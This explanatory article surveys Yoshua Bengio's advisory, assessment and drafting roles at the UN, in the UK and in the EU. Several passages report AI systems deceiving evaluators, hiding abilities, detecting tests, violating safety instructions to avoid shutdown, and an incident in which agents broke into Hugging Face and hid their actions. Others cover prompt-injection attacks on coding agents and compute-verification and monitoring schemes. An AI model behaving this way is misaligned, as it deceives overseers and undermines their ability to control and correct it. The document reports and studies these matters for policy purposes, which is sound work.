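# Yoshua Bengio's international advisory posts at the UN, in the UK and in the EU

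## The posts and the three kinds of work they involve

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. He shared the 2018 A.M. Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for pioneering work on deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI systems. According to his website, he is the most-cited living scientist in any field by total citations. Since August 2023, the United Nations, the UK government and the European Union have each given him official work on AI.

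In 2023 Bengio decided to devote the rest of his career to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile on the site of the nonprofit he founded two years later. That July he testified before a US Senate subcommittee and argued for caution, regulation and investment in research. Obvia's *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, summarizes his essays from the period, which dealt with "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, and with the threat such systems could pose to democracy. In one essay he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The officials who appointed him were therefore choosing someone who had already made policy recommendations to legislators, which matters most for the posts in which he may not make any.

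The first appointment came on 3 August 2023, within weeks of the Senate hearing, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Scientific Advisory Board on science and technology with Bengio among its seven outside scholars. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio appointed Member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) gives the full list. On 7 September the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the first progress report of a new team inside the British science ministry, listed him first among the team's advisers. The same government commissioned him on 2 November to chair an international report on the science of AI risk. In September 2024 the European Commission named him as one of the chairs leading the drafting of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, in an announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring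 (2024). In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed him to its new scientific panel on AI. The panel's members then elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

| Exact title | Appointer and date | Colleagues | Term | Output | Legal force of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | UN Secretary-General, 3 August 2023 | 13 at the founding: six outside scholars and seven UN members | No fixed end for ordinary members | Advice and science briefs for the Secretary-General; briefings for senior UN managers | None |
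| Member, expert advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce | UK government, 7 September 2023 | Six at the start | No public end date | Advice to the Taskforce | None |
| Chair, International AI Safety Report (at first the "State of the Science" Report) | UK government, as summit host, 2 November 2023 | Over 100 experts for the 2026 edition, including a writing team of over 30 | No public end date | Interim report, May 2024; full reports, January 2025 and February 2026 | None |
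| Chair, Working Group 3 (technical risk mitigation), EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | EU AI Office, 30 September 2024 | 12 other chairs and vice-chairs | Until the final text of 10 July 2025 | The Code, jointly with the other chairs and vice-chairs | Voluntary; after official endorsement, companies that sign can use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Member and co-chair, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly (member, February 2026); the Panel's members (co-chair, 3 March 2026) | 39 | 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (as member) | Annual report, with a preliminary report on 1 July 2026; optional thematic briefs | None |

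Only the Panel seat has a set end date, which Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington gives in her account of the appointments. The United Nations' terms of reference (2025) for the Scientific Advisory Board set one-year terms for the two co-chairs and no term for anyone else. The board's outputs in the table come from the United Nations workplan (2025), and the date of the Panel's preliminary report comes from the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

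Bengio was one of five chairs who worked on the EU Code, which had no overall chair. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, split the work among four groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the one on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake chaired the one on the companies' internal governance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) attributes the final text jointly to "13 independent experts", who were the five chairs and eight vice-chairs. Bengio's two vice-chairs came from circles he already worked in. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the safety report that Bengio chaired, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, once a researcher at Mila, had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute,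 the successor to the Taskforce.

### Advising, assessing and drafting

These posts involve three kinds of work, and a member of one body may be allowed to do things that a member of another may not. *Advising* means giving officials expert opinion, often in confidence, that they are free to ignore. Bengio did this for the Secretary-General and for the Taskforce. *Assessing*, the UN Panel's job, means publishing a summary of the scientific evidence without recommending policy. *Drafting*, his work on the EU Code, means writing the text of rules that companies will be expected to follow. The three differ in who sees the result, whether it may include recommendations, and whether anyone must act on it.

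An adviser writes for a small audience. Members of the Scientific Advisory Board, for instance, have to keep its discussions and documents confidential. This lets the adviser be blunt and recommend whatever seems right, and the official can ignore the advice without giving reasons. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the advice had any influence.

Assessment works in nearly the opposite way. The UN Panel's reports go to all member states at the same time and to the public, but nobody has to respond to them, and they must be what the UN calls "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may write that a risk is growing or that the evidence for a safeguard is thin, but it may not tell governments to adopt the safeguard. This restriction is useful because governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the facts.

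A drafter's job is to write instructions, so the ban on recommending makes no sense there. A drafter is limited because other people decide what happens to the text. The AI Office selected and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it also assesses the finished Code, together with the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may then approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding EU measure that would give it general validity across the Union. If the officials had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules.

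Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance another way. Of the three kinds of work, only drafting produces something that gives companies a practical reason to change what they do.

Bengio serves in several of the posts in a *personal capacity*, meaning as an individual and not as the representative of a government, an employer or the appointing body. The Scientific Advisory Board's terms of reference require this, and Guterres said the same of the Panel's members in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Bengio therefore does not represent Canada or LawZero on the Panel, and his own statements do not commit the bodies he sits on.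 In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he argued in *TIME* for stronger regulatory oversight. He was free to do so as a private scientist, but the Panel he co-chairs could not have published the same argument.

### A hard case: the International AI Safety Report

The report that Bengio chairs for the UK is harder to classify. The UK government alone appointed him chair, eight weeks after putting him on the Taskforce's advisory board. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which coordinated the work, as AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* shows. The Crown owns the copyright in the 2026 edition. If the classification depended only on who appointed the chair, the report would count as advice to the British government.

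Both appointments also trace back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Taskforce spent its first months preparing for the summit, and Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of Bengio's advisory board, was also one of the Prime Minister's representatives for it. On the first day, the 29 countries present and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed to support a report for that purpose. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the report and agreed to provide the secretariat. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair*, Bengio described the task as establishing "the scientific lay of the land"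 as a common basis for what came next.

The mandate, however, is for an assessment. The report was to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. It was to be public, and no government promised to act on it. Its model was the work of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

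The writers' control over the text supports the same conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel, who gave only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. The United States attended the Bletchley summit but is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition. The report was still published, whereas an adviser who lost a government's interest would have lost the audience for the advice.

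Assessment still has some influence over policy, because choosing what to assess steers attention. The summit had settled on frontier AI before Bengio's team began writing. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier and leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. One reason Bengio gives in the foreword is that a narrower report would complement the new UN Panel, which elected him co-chair the following month. The report also surveys risk management practices and technical safeguards at length, and a summary of which safeguards work is close to a list of what a regulator might require. It does not recommend requirements, so it belongs with assessment, though it is a borderline case.

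As chair, Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and oversaw it from beginning to end, but he and his colleagues write that it does not necessarily represent his views. Its findings are therefore weak evidence of what he thinks.

### The UN advisory body he did not join

Three UN expert groups that deal with AI have similar names, and Bengio has sat on two of them. He has not sat on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres announced on 26 October 2023, twelve weeks after the Scientific Advisory Board. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, and Bengio is not among them. He is also absent from its later *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which names Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika of Google as co-chairs.

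The two UN bodies are easy to confuse. The British statement of November 2023 introduced Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and a few paragraphs later said that his report would inform the UN's "Artificial Intelligence Advisory Body". Bengio was not a member of this second body, though Schaake, his fellow chair on the EU Code, was.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI did advisory work, but in public. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made policy recommendations that anyone could read. Advisory work is often secret, but it does not have to be. It differs from assessment in that advisers are free to recommend policy. The body's first recommendation was to create an independent international scientific panel on AI that would report annually. The General Assembly created one in August 2025, and Bengio, who was not a member of the advisory body,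 now co-chairs it.

### Which posts he still holds

As of December 2026, Bengio holds three of the five posts. His website still listed his seat on the Scientific Advisory Board and his role as chair of the International AI Safety Report in mid-November, and the United Nations' *Board Members* page listed him in May. The Scientific Advisory Board serves the Secretary-General, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so its future depends partly on his successor. Bengio's Panel seat runs until February 2029.

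The EU post ended when the chairs delivered the Code in July 2025. The British advisory seat has probably lapsed too. The Taskforce no longer exists under that name, and Bengio's own current biography does not mention this role. Obvia describes him as a scientific adviser to the AI Safety Institute, but that is the old name of the AI Security Institute. He still works with the institute, whose staff formed the secretariat of the 2026 safety report together with Mila's.

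## Advising officials: the UN Scientific Advisory Board and the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

Bengio joined the UN Scientific Advisory Board and the advisory board of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in late summer 2023. The UN board has since published about a dozen briefs, two of them on AI, so outsiders can read at least part of its advice to officials. The UK government turned the taskforce into an institute within months, and the influence of the taskforce's board is harder to trace.

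### How the Scientific Advisory Board works

Only two of the seven outside scholars on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, Bengio and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, are computer scientists. The others work in marine science, ecology, neuroscience, law and the humanities. The board also includes senior scientists from five UN agencies, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research body. A leaflet from the board lists 11 partner networks that together represent more than 100,000 scientists, including the International Science Council.

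Under the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Terms of Reference*, members are unpaid, though the UN covers their travel and daily expenses. They must declare any conflict of interest that bears on a discussion, but the terms do not require them to withdraw from it. Despite the confidentiality rule, they may talk to journalists, but only in their own name unless specifically asked to represent the board or the UN. The two co-chairs serve for one year, can be re-elected, and set priorities with the Secretary-General. The full board needs to meet in person only once a year, and smaller groups can form to work on particular questions.

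An earlier board of the same name, which existed from 2014 to 2016, had 26 scientists. They had little access to the Secretary-General, whom they reached through an annual report and a yearly retreat, and their secretariat was in Paris, far from the daily decisions in New York. The United Nations' *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme* (2025), the project document behind the new board's funding, describes what the planners changed. They put the secretariat in the Secretary-General's executive office, within the team that supports senior-level decisions, added the partner networks, and assigned the research to UN University.

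The planners asked for a small budget of $2.14 million for June 2024 to the end of 2027, or roughly $600,000 a year. UN University gets $1.27 million of that. The money has to come from donors, and the planners rated a shortfall as "possible".

Board members, partner networks and UN leaders suggest topics for the briefs. A team at UN University, planned as a research lead, one research officer and an administrator, then gathers the evidence, drafts the text and circulates it for a quick review. Board members therefore comment on drafts more than they write them. Before a brief goes on the website, the executive office reviews it for risks and a committee of UN officials approves it.

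The planners aimed to write 12 short briefs a year but publish only six on the website, so they apparently expected about half to stay internal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page lists 11, published between 14 January 2025 and 19 March 2026. Nine of these came out in 2025, three more than the target. The US-based Social Science Research Council, one of the partner networks, lists a twelfth, on tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems. Most of the subjects, such as deep-sea mining, neurotechnology, small nuclear reactors and the biology of aging, are far from Bengio's field. The board also surveys coming developments across science, and its *Horizon Scanning 2026* drew on 192 scientists and technologists.

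### The brief on verification

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's first AI brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, came out on 13 June 2025. It deals with a problem familiar from arms control. Major powers that see advanced AI as a matter of national security may race because they cannot tell what the others are doing. Verification would let one party confirm another's claims, for example about the size of a training run (the computing job that produces a model) or the safety tests a developer ran. It would have to do so without exposing trade secrets or weakening the model's security.

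The board judged that current techniques for looking inside a model are not reliable enough to satisfy another party. It focused instead on what outsiders can check now or soon: how much computing power a developer uses and where, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared safety procedures. It described four ways to check these things. Human auditors can inspect a developer, given some access and trust. Software can keep audit trails that are hard to falsify, perhaps with cryptography. Hardware can generate evidence of what it has computed. Legal protection can let whistleblowers confirm or contradict their employer's claims.

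The board thought computing power, or "compute", the most promising place to start, and gave five reasons:

- Compute is necessary. Training the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of it, and the amount had doubled about every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because it fills large data centers.
- It is excludable. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a government can withhold a chip. The board noted that this also makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict chip exports.
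- It is quantifiable, for instance in operations per second, so an agreement could set clear limits.
- It is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a system would need the consent of relatively few players.

The first reason matters most. If developers learned to train equally capable models with far less compute, an inspector could still count chips as easily as before, but would miss important models by monitoring only the largest training runs.

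For these reasons, the board outlined a reporting scheme. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check for that notice before granting access. Only large training runs would require notice, which would spare smaller firms. The scheme could later grow into a licensing system, with large-scale compute reserved for certified developers from participating countries. The board called this technically feasible but did not address the politics. However, the check depends on the supplier being separate from the developer, and a company training in its own data centers would be checking its own notice.

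Checks built into the hardware might close that gap. A chip could prove certain facts about a training run without revealing anything else, which would be useful when rivals cannot agree on an auditor. Optimistic experts thought such hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. That range is too wide to plan a treaty around easily, and the board did not try to narrow it. It recommended starting with audit trails and developers' own reports, because even in a good case sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips.

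In the meantime there are partial measures, each with a known weakness. Some recent chips already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on their private data, such as one side's model and the other's test, and learn only the result. The board doubted that this would be secure against every state. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips could show how much computing a data center is doing, but not what it is computing. Rivals could also jointly build and guard a neutral data center. The stronger schemes would require inspectors to rule out secret backdoors in the equipment and make sure that nobody had smuggled or altered chips before installation.

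### The brief on deception

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's second AI brief, *AI Deception*, published on 19 March 2026, is about whether a model behaves in a safety test as it would elsewhere. Verification cannot establish this, although it can establish that a developer ran the test.

The board distinguished deception, in which a model misleads people or other systems about what it knows, intends or can do, from ordinary factual error, which makes a model merely unreliable. Its examples of deception included flattery, meaning agreeing with users the model knows are wrong, and hiding abilities or appearing aligned with developers' aims during evaluation. The board said such behavior had already appeared in both specialized and general-purpose models.

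The board gave several causes of deception by AI systems. Training may reward it by accident, as when users rate agreeable answers highly. A system may also learn to deceive from its training data, or do so because it helps the system reach a goal or avoid correction or shutdown. The board worried most about oversight, because systems that could mislead evaluators would make the tests that regulators and companies depend on less reliable. It also warned of misinformation and political polarization.

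The board found no single remedy convincing. Evaluators can analyze a system's text, test it from outside or inspect its internals. Developers can change the incentives in training, or limit a system's autonomy and access, but the system may adapt. The board therefore called for international cooperation, shared evaluation standards and action before more deceptive systems come into wide use. The Panel, whose members had elected Bengio co-chair sixteen days earlier, could not have made such recommendations.

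He also helped to present the brief. On 19 May 2026 the board launched a podcast, Science Forward. In the first episode, *What happens when AI learns to lie?* (2026), Bengio and the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix discussed deceptive AI for about 15 minutes.

### What can be credited to Bengio

Neither brief can be treated as Bengio's own work. In a note to the verification brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board attributed the views to its independent scientists as a group. It thanked two outside reviewers and 15 participants in an expert roundtable, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but did not single out any board member. Bengio shares responsibility for the text with the other outside scholars. Only he and Li work on AI, so the others probably relied on the two of them more than usual, but the confidentiality rule hides who argued for what.

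Bengio's link to the deception brief is closer. On the page that presents it, the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends seven further works. Bengio is the lead author of two, the first International AI Safety Report and a 2025 paper on the catastrophic risks of superintelligent agents, and Stix is the lead author of a third. The 2025 paper also proposes "Scientist AI", a supposedly safer design that Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is pursuing, so the board was referring officials to a member's own research program. The reading list is modest evidence of his influence, since almost any list on this subject in 2026 would have included the safety report, whoever sat on the board. Together with the podcast, though, it makes it likely that Bengio contributed noticeably to the deception brief. There is less evidence that he contributed to the verification brief.

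The United Nations had set a goal that, each year, five decisions by its senior committees should reflect options informed by the board. Staff were to count these decisions in an internal tracking system, which does not help outsiders tell whether UN leaders acted on either brief.

The public signs of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's influence on Guterres are indirect. In September 2025, three months after the verification brief, he met the members in New York. The board's *Annual Retreat of the Scientific Advisory Board* reports that he welcomed their contributions and spoke of linking science with ethics and political decisions, but it does not connect the AI brief with any decision. A year later, Guterres was using language close to the board's. On 16 September 2026, he warned that isolated and "unverifiable" pauses in AI development would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's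 *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Neither Xinhua report quotes Guterres mentioning the board, so his statements cannot be confidently traced to its briefs. In September he instead cited warnings from people who build AI. By then Bengio also had other ways of reaching UN leaders, including the Panel and the Security Council, so if his views did reach Guterres, it may not have been through the board. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, a week after Guterres's warning, Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, mandatory reporting of security incidents and compulsory liability insurance.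 He argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. The board had described licensing only as something a reporting scheme might enable. Bengio was speaking for himself, much more bluntly than the board does, and did not mention its briefs.

### The board after Guterres

The Security Council still had not agreed on a successor to Guterres in early December, with only weeks left in his term, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The next secretary-general's position on the board is therefore not yet known.

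The UN Scientific Advisory Board can formally continue under a new Secretary-General. Its terms set no end date and do not tie it to Guterres, and its budget covers another year. But its secretariat sits in the Secretary-General's office, Guterres's successor will have new priorities, and the UN planned to produce briefs only until mid-2026. The earlier board ended in 2016, the year Ban Ki-moon's term as Secretary-General ran out, and Guterres waited more than six years to appoint another. The move from Paris to New York gave the new board better access, but it may also have made the board more dependent on the Secretary-General's interest.

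### The Taskforce's advisory board

The British taskforce was a larger undertaking. The government announced it in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair in June and reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. When he arrived, the science ministry employed one researcher with frontier AI experience. The taskforce aimed to build a research team inside government that could test advanced models, so that AI companies would not be, in Hogarth's phrase, "marking their own homework".

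On 7 September 2023 Hogarth gave the team its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and announced the advisory board. He explained that some risks from frontier AI touch national security, so the board should bring AI researchers together with security officials. Of the first seven members in the UK government's announcement, three came from the security side:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
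- Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security

Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, were the two AI researchers on the UK taskforce's advisory board. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to advise on uses of AI in everyday services. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, had a background in startups.

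Hogarth called the Taskforce's board "external", though its three security members held government posts. Bengio sat on it beside the head of an intelligence agency, and the team it advised had the money and staff to follow up a technical suggestion. At the UN, by contrast, he advised through briefs that other people drafted for a general readership of officials.

ARC Evals, one of the first research partners the Taskforce contracted, began at the Alignment Research Center, which board member Christiano had co-founded. The government said its normal conflict-of-interest rules would apply to all appointments.

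The Taskforce emphasised frontier risks, but others in Britain had different priorities. In the week of the announcement, the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, launched its own AI taskforce to press for laws protecting workers. That May, the Labour MP Mick Whitley had introduced a bill based on freedom from discrimination at work, a say for workers in decisions that affect them, and a right to know how employers use their data. Computer Weekly reported these efforts alongside the Taskforce but did not present them as a response to it. They nevertheless point to the main objection to the Taskforce's focus, which is that AI systems were already affecting people at work while the government was spending its money on more capable future systems.

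Hogarth defended the focus by arguing that more capable models could make cyberattacks and biological threats worse, and that only a neutral body with access to the models could measure this. He also said the work would help show what AI could do for the whole country. The Taskforce also brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to develop tests of models' social effects. This only partly answers the objection, because such tests do not give workers any rights against their employers. The two programs could have run side by side, but only the Taskforce's had £100 million in funding.

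The advisory board's work after September 2023 is much less clear. Hogarth said that more members would follow, but gave no meeting schedule or account of any advice. His second progress report came out on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's summary of it had entries for recruitment, partnerships, computing facilities and the research program, but none for the board. The Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, whose *First Progress Report* lists the recruitment of the board, "including Yoshua Bengio", among the team's early achievements.

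The AISI page confirms his appointment, but not whether the board ever met or whether his seat carried over to the institute.

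## Assessing evidence without recommending policy: the UN scientific panel on AI

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with one resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, member states discuss policy and try to build consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither body may deal with military AI. Bengio's argument for keeping the Panel out of policy depends partly on the Dialogue.

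### The choice of members

The resolution passed by consensus, the United Nations notes, but that consensus had broken down by the time the Assembly appointed the Panel. An open call had drawn more than 2,600 applications, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, and Guterres put forward 40 names. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

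The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, serve for three years.

Some of the governments that welcomed the Panel also made requests of it. China asked it to treat capacity-building in poorer countries as a core issue. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

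At their first meeting in March, the members elected Ressa co-chair alongside Bengio. She has spent her career working on disinformation, so the two covered very different parts of the subject.

### The preliminary report

The Panel had less than four months between that meeting and its first deadline. Its members gathered in Madrid for three days in April and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Ressa said at the launch on 1 July that the writing took "about a month and a half", according to the UN transcript. Three people from UN University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the Panel on substance.

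Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the members share a "broad consensus" but need not endorse every point. Readers therefore cannot tell which findings all 40 accept.

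The UN Scientific Panel on AI found that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its figures run to May 2026 at the latest. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best result rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR, the evaluator that tracks this measure, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

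Tests of AI models had meanwhile become less reliable, because models can memorize published answers and some detect when they are being tested. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own toward a goal, will follow instructions. In laboratory settings, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

The Panel also documented how few actors control the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

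AI was already causing some harm. Abusers had turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualized deepfakes. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code could make widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. AI also had benefits, but they depended on local conditions. In India, AI had helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and the screening prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the patients identified.

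The Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions in seven areas. Economists' forecasts ranged from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of this reduction, and whether it was enough to make a deliberate pandemic likely, remained poorly understood. There was no common standard for measuring AI's environmental impact. The other gaps concerned the supply chain, long-run effects on individuals and society, and whether existing AI rules are effective.

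Bengio's influence on the text is easiest to see in its references. The Panel centered its account on an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it. The Panel cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, both for this dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A panel without him might well have cited the report too, since few other surveys cover these topics.

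### Bengio's argument for making no recommendations

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked why the Panel had made no recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter, for example, asked why it had not called for an international body to examine models before release. Bengio's fullest answer in the United Nations transcript came near the end of the session.

He began by distinguishing truth from preferences. Whether AI agents disobey instructions is a question of fact, but how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research depends on what people want. The distinction is reasonably sound, although a panel makes a judgment about what matters when it decides which facts deserve attention.

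Bengio claimed that mixing evidence with policy recommendations distorts the truth. He said recommendations would politicize the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, and he cited the political wrangling over summaries by the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The example is imperfect because governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so the trouble comes from governments negotiating over the scientists' text rather than from scientists giving advice. That is a reason to keep governments away from the draft, which the UN has done. Still, governments would presumably fight harder over a text that recommended policy, and the United States already suspected the UN of trying to regulate AI.

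The last step in the argument was that the UN has another place for policy. The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, has a political mandate to seek agreement among states. As Ressa put it, "The prescribing happens next week in Geneva". This is the weakest step, because a mandate to discuss policy and build consensus does not include the power to decide it, and the country with three quarters of the computing power objects to both the Dialogue and the Panel.

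The Panel had also found little evidence about which governance instruments work, so recommendations on that subject would have had little scientific support even if the mandate had allowed them. Bengio did not give this as a reason for not recommending policy.

### The climate precedent

A reporter from the news agency AFP raised the most serious objection. She said that thirty years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on describing the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts later joined the fight against climate change and told governments what to do. She asked why an AI panel should repeat the experience.

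Bengio replied that many scientists, including Ressa and himself, were active in policy discussions outside the UN. He thereby largely concedes that description is not enough, and his argument comes to depend on scientists being able to keep their advocacy separate from their UN role. Slow progress on climate does show that governments can ignore a description, but the objection doesn't account for the fact that they can ignore a recommendation just as easily.

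Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, takes a more favorable view of the precedent in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity can spur collective action when they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. They do this by giving governments a formal role, such as helping to define the questions and reviewing drafts. Involving governments slows the work. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, while the AI panel has to report annually. Governments may find it easier to disregard a report they had no part in.

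### Options that read like recommendations

In practice, the Panel did not entirely separate facts from preferences, but much of its policy material is consistent with Bengio's distinction between them. For instance, it wrote that national safety institutes "may help to build capacity". This is a claim about what a measure could achieve, and a government that does not want that result can ignore it.

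Other sentences go further and make mild recommendations. The Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that the "most urgent governance shift required" was from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It argued against banning all access to generative AI for minors. The Panel, itself a UN body, also called a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, states and scientists "one promising option".

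Guterres proposed a Global AI Fund, while the Panel wrote only that financing of this kind "may help". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* overstates the Panel's role by treating the fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to the concentration of AI.

### The Security Council speech

Bengio's two roles were closest in September 2026. On 21 September, the Panel released its first thematic brief, about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system.

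The Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents. It found that OpenAI's case involved neglect of basic cybersecurity, but worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control. It reviewed safeguards from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

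Two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. He said states should agree that no company or country may develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He asked for proof of safety before training, and for licensing and liability insurance like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also called the AI race "the product of choices", rejecting the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice.

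All the evidence suggests that Bengio was speaking for himself. His published text gives his title as "Professor" and never mentions the Panel, whose mandate would have ruled out most of what he asked for. The meeting's theme, AI and international security, also went beyond the Panel's civilian remit. But audiences could easily miss the distinction. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) introduced him as the Panel's co-chair, while The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) called him a Turing Award winner. He could have made his role clear in one sentence, as Ressa did at the July launch when she prefaced a remark about citizens putting pressure on governments with "This is me speaking not as a panel chair".

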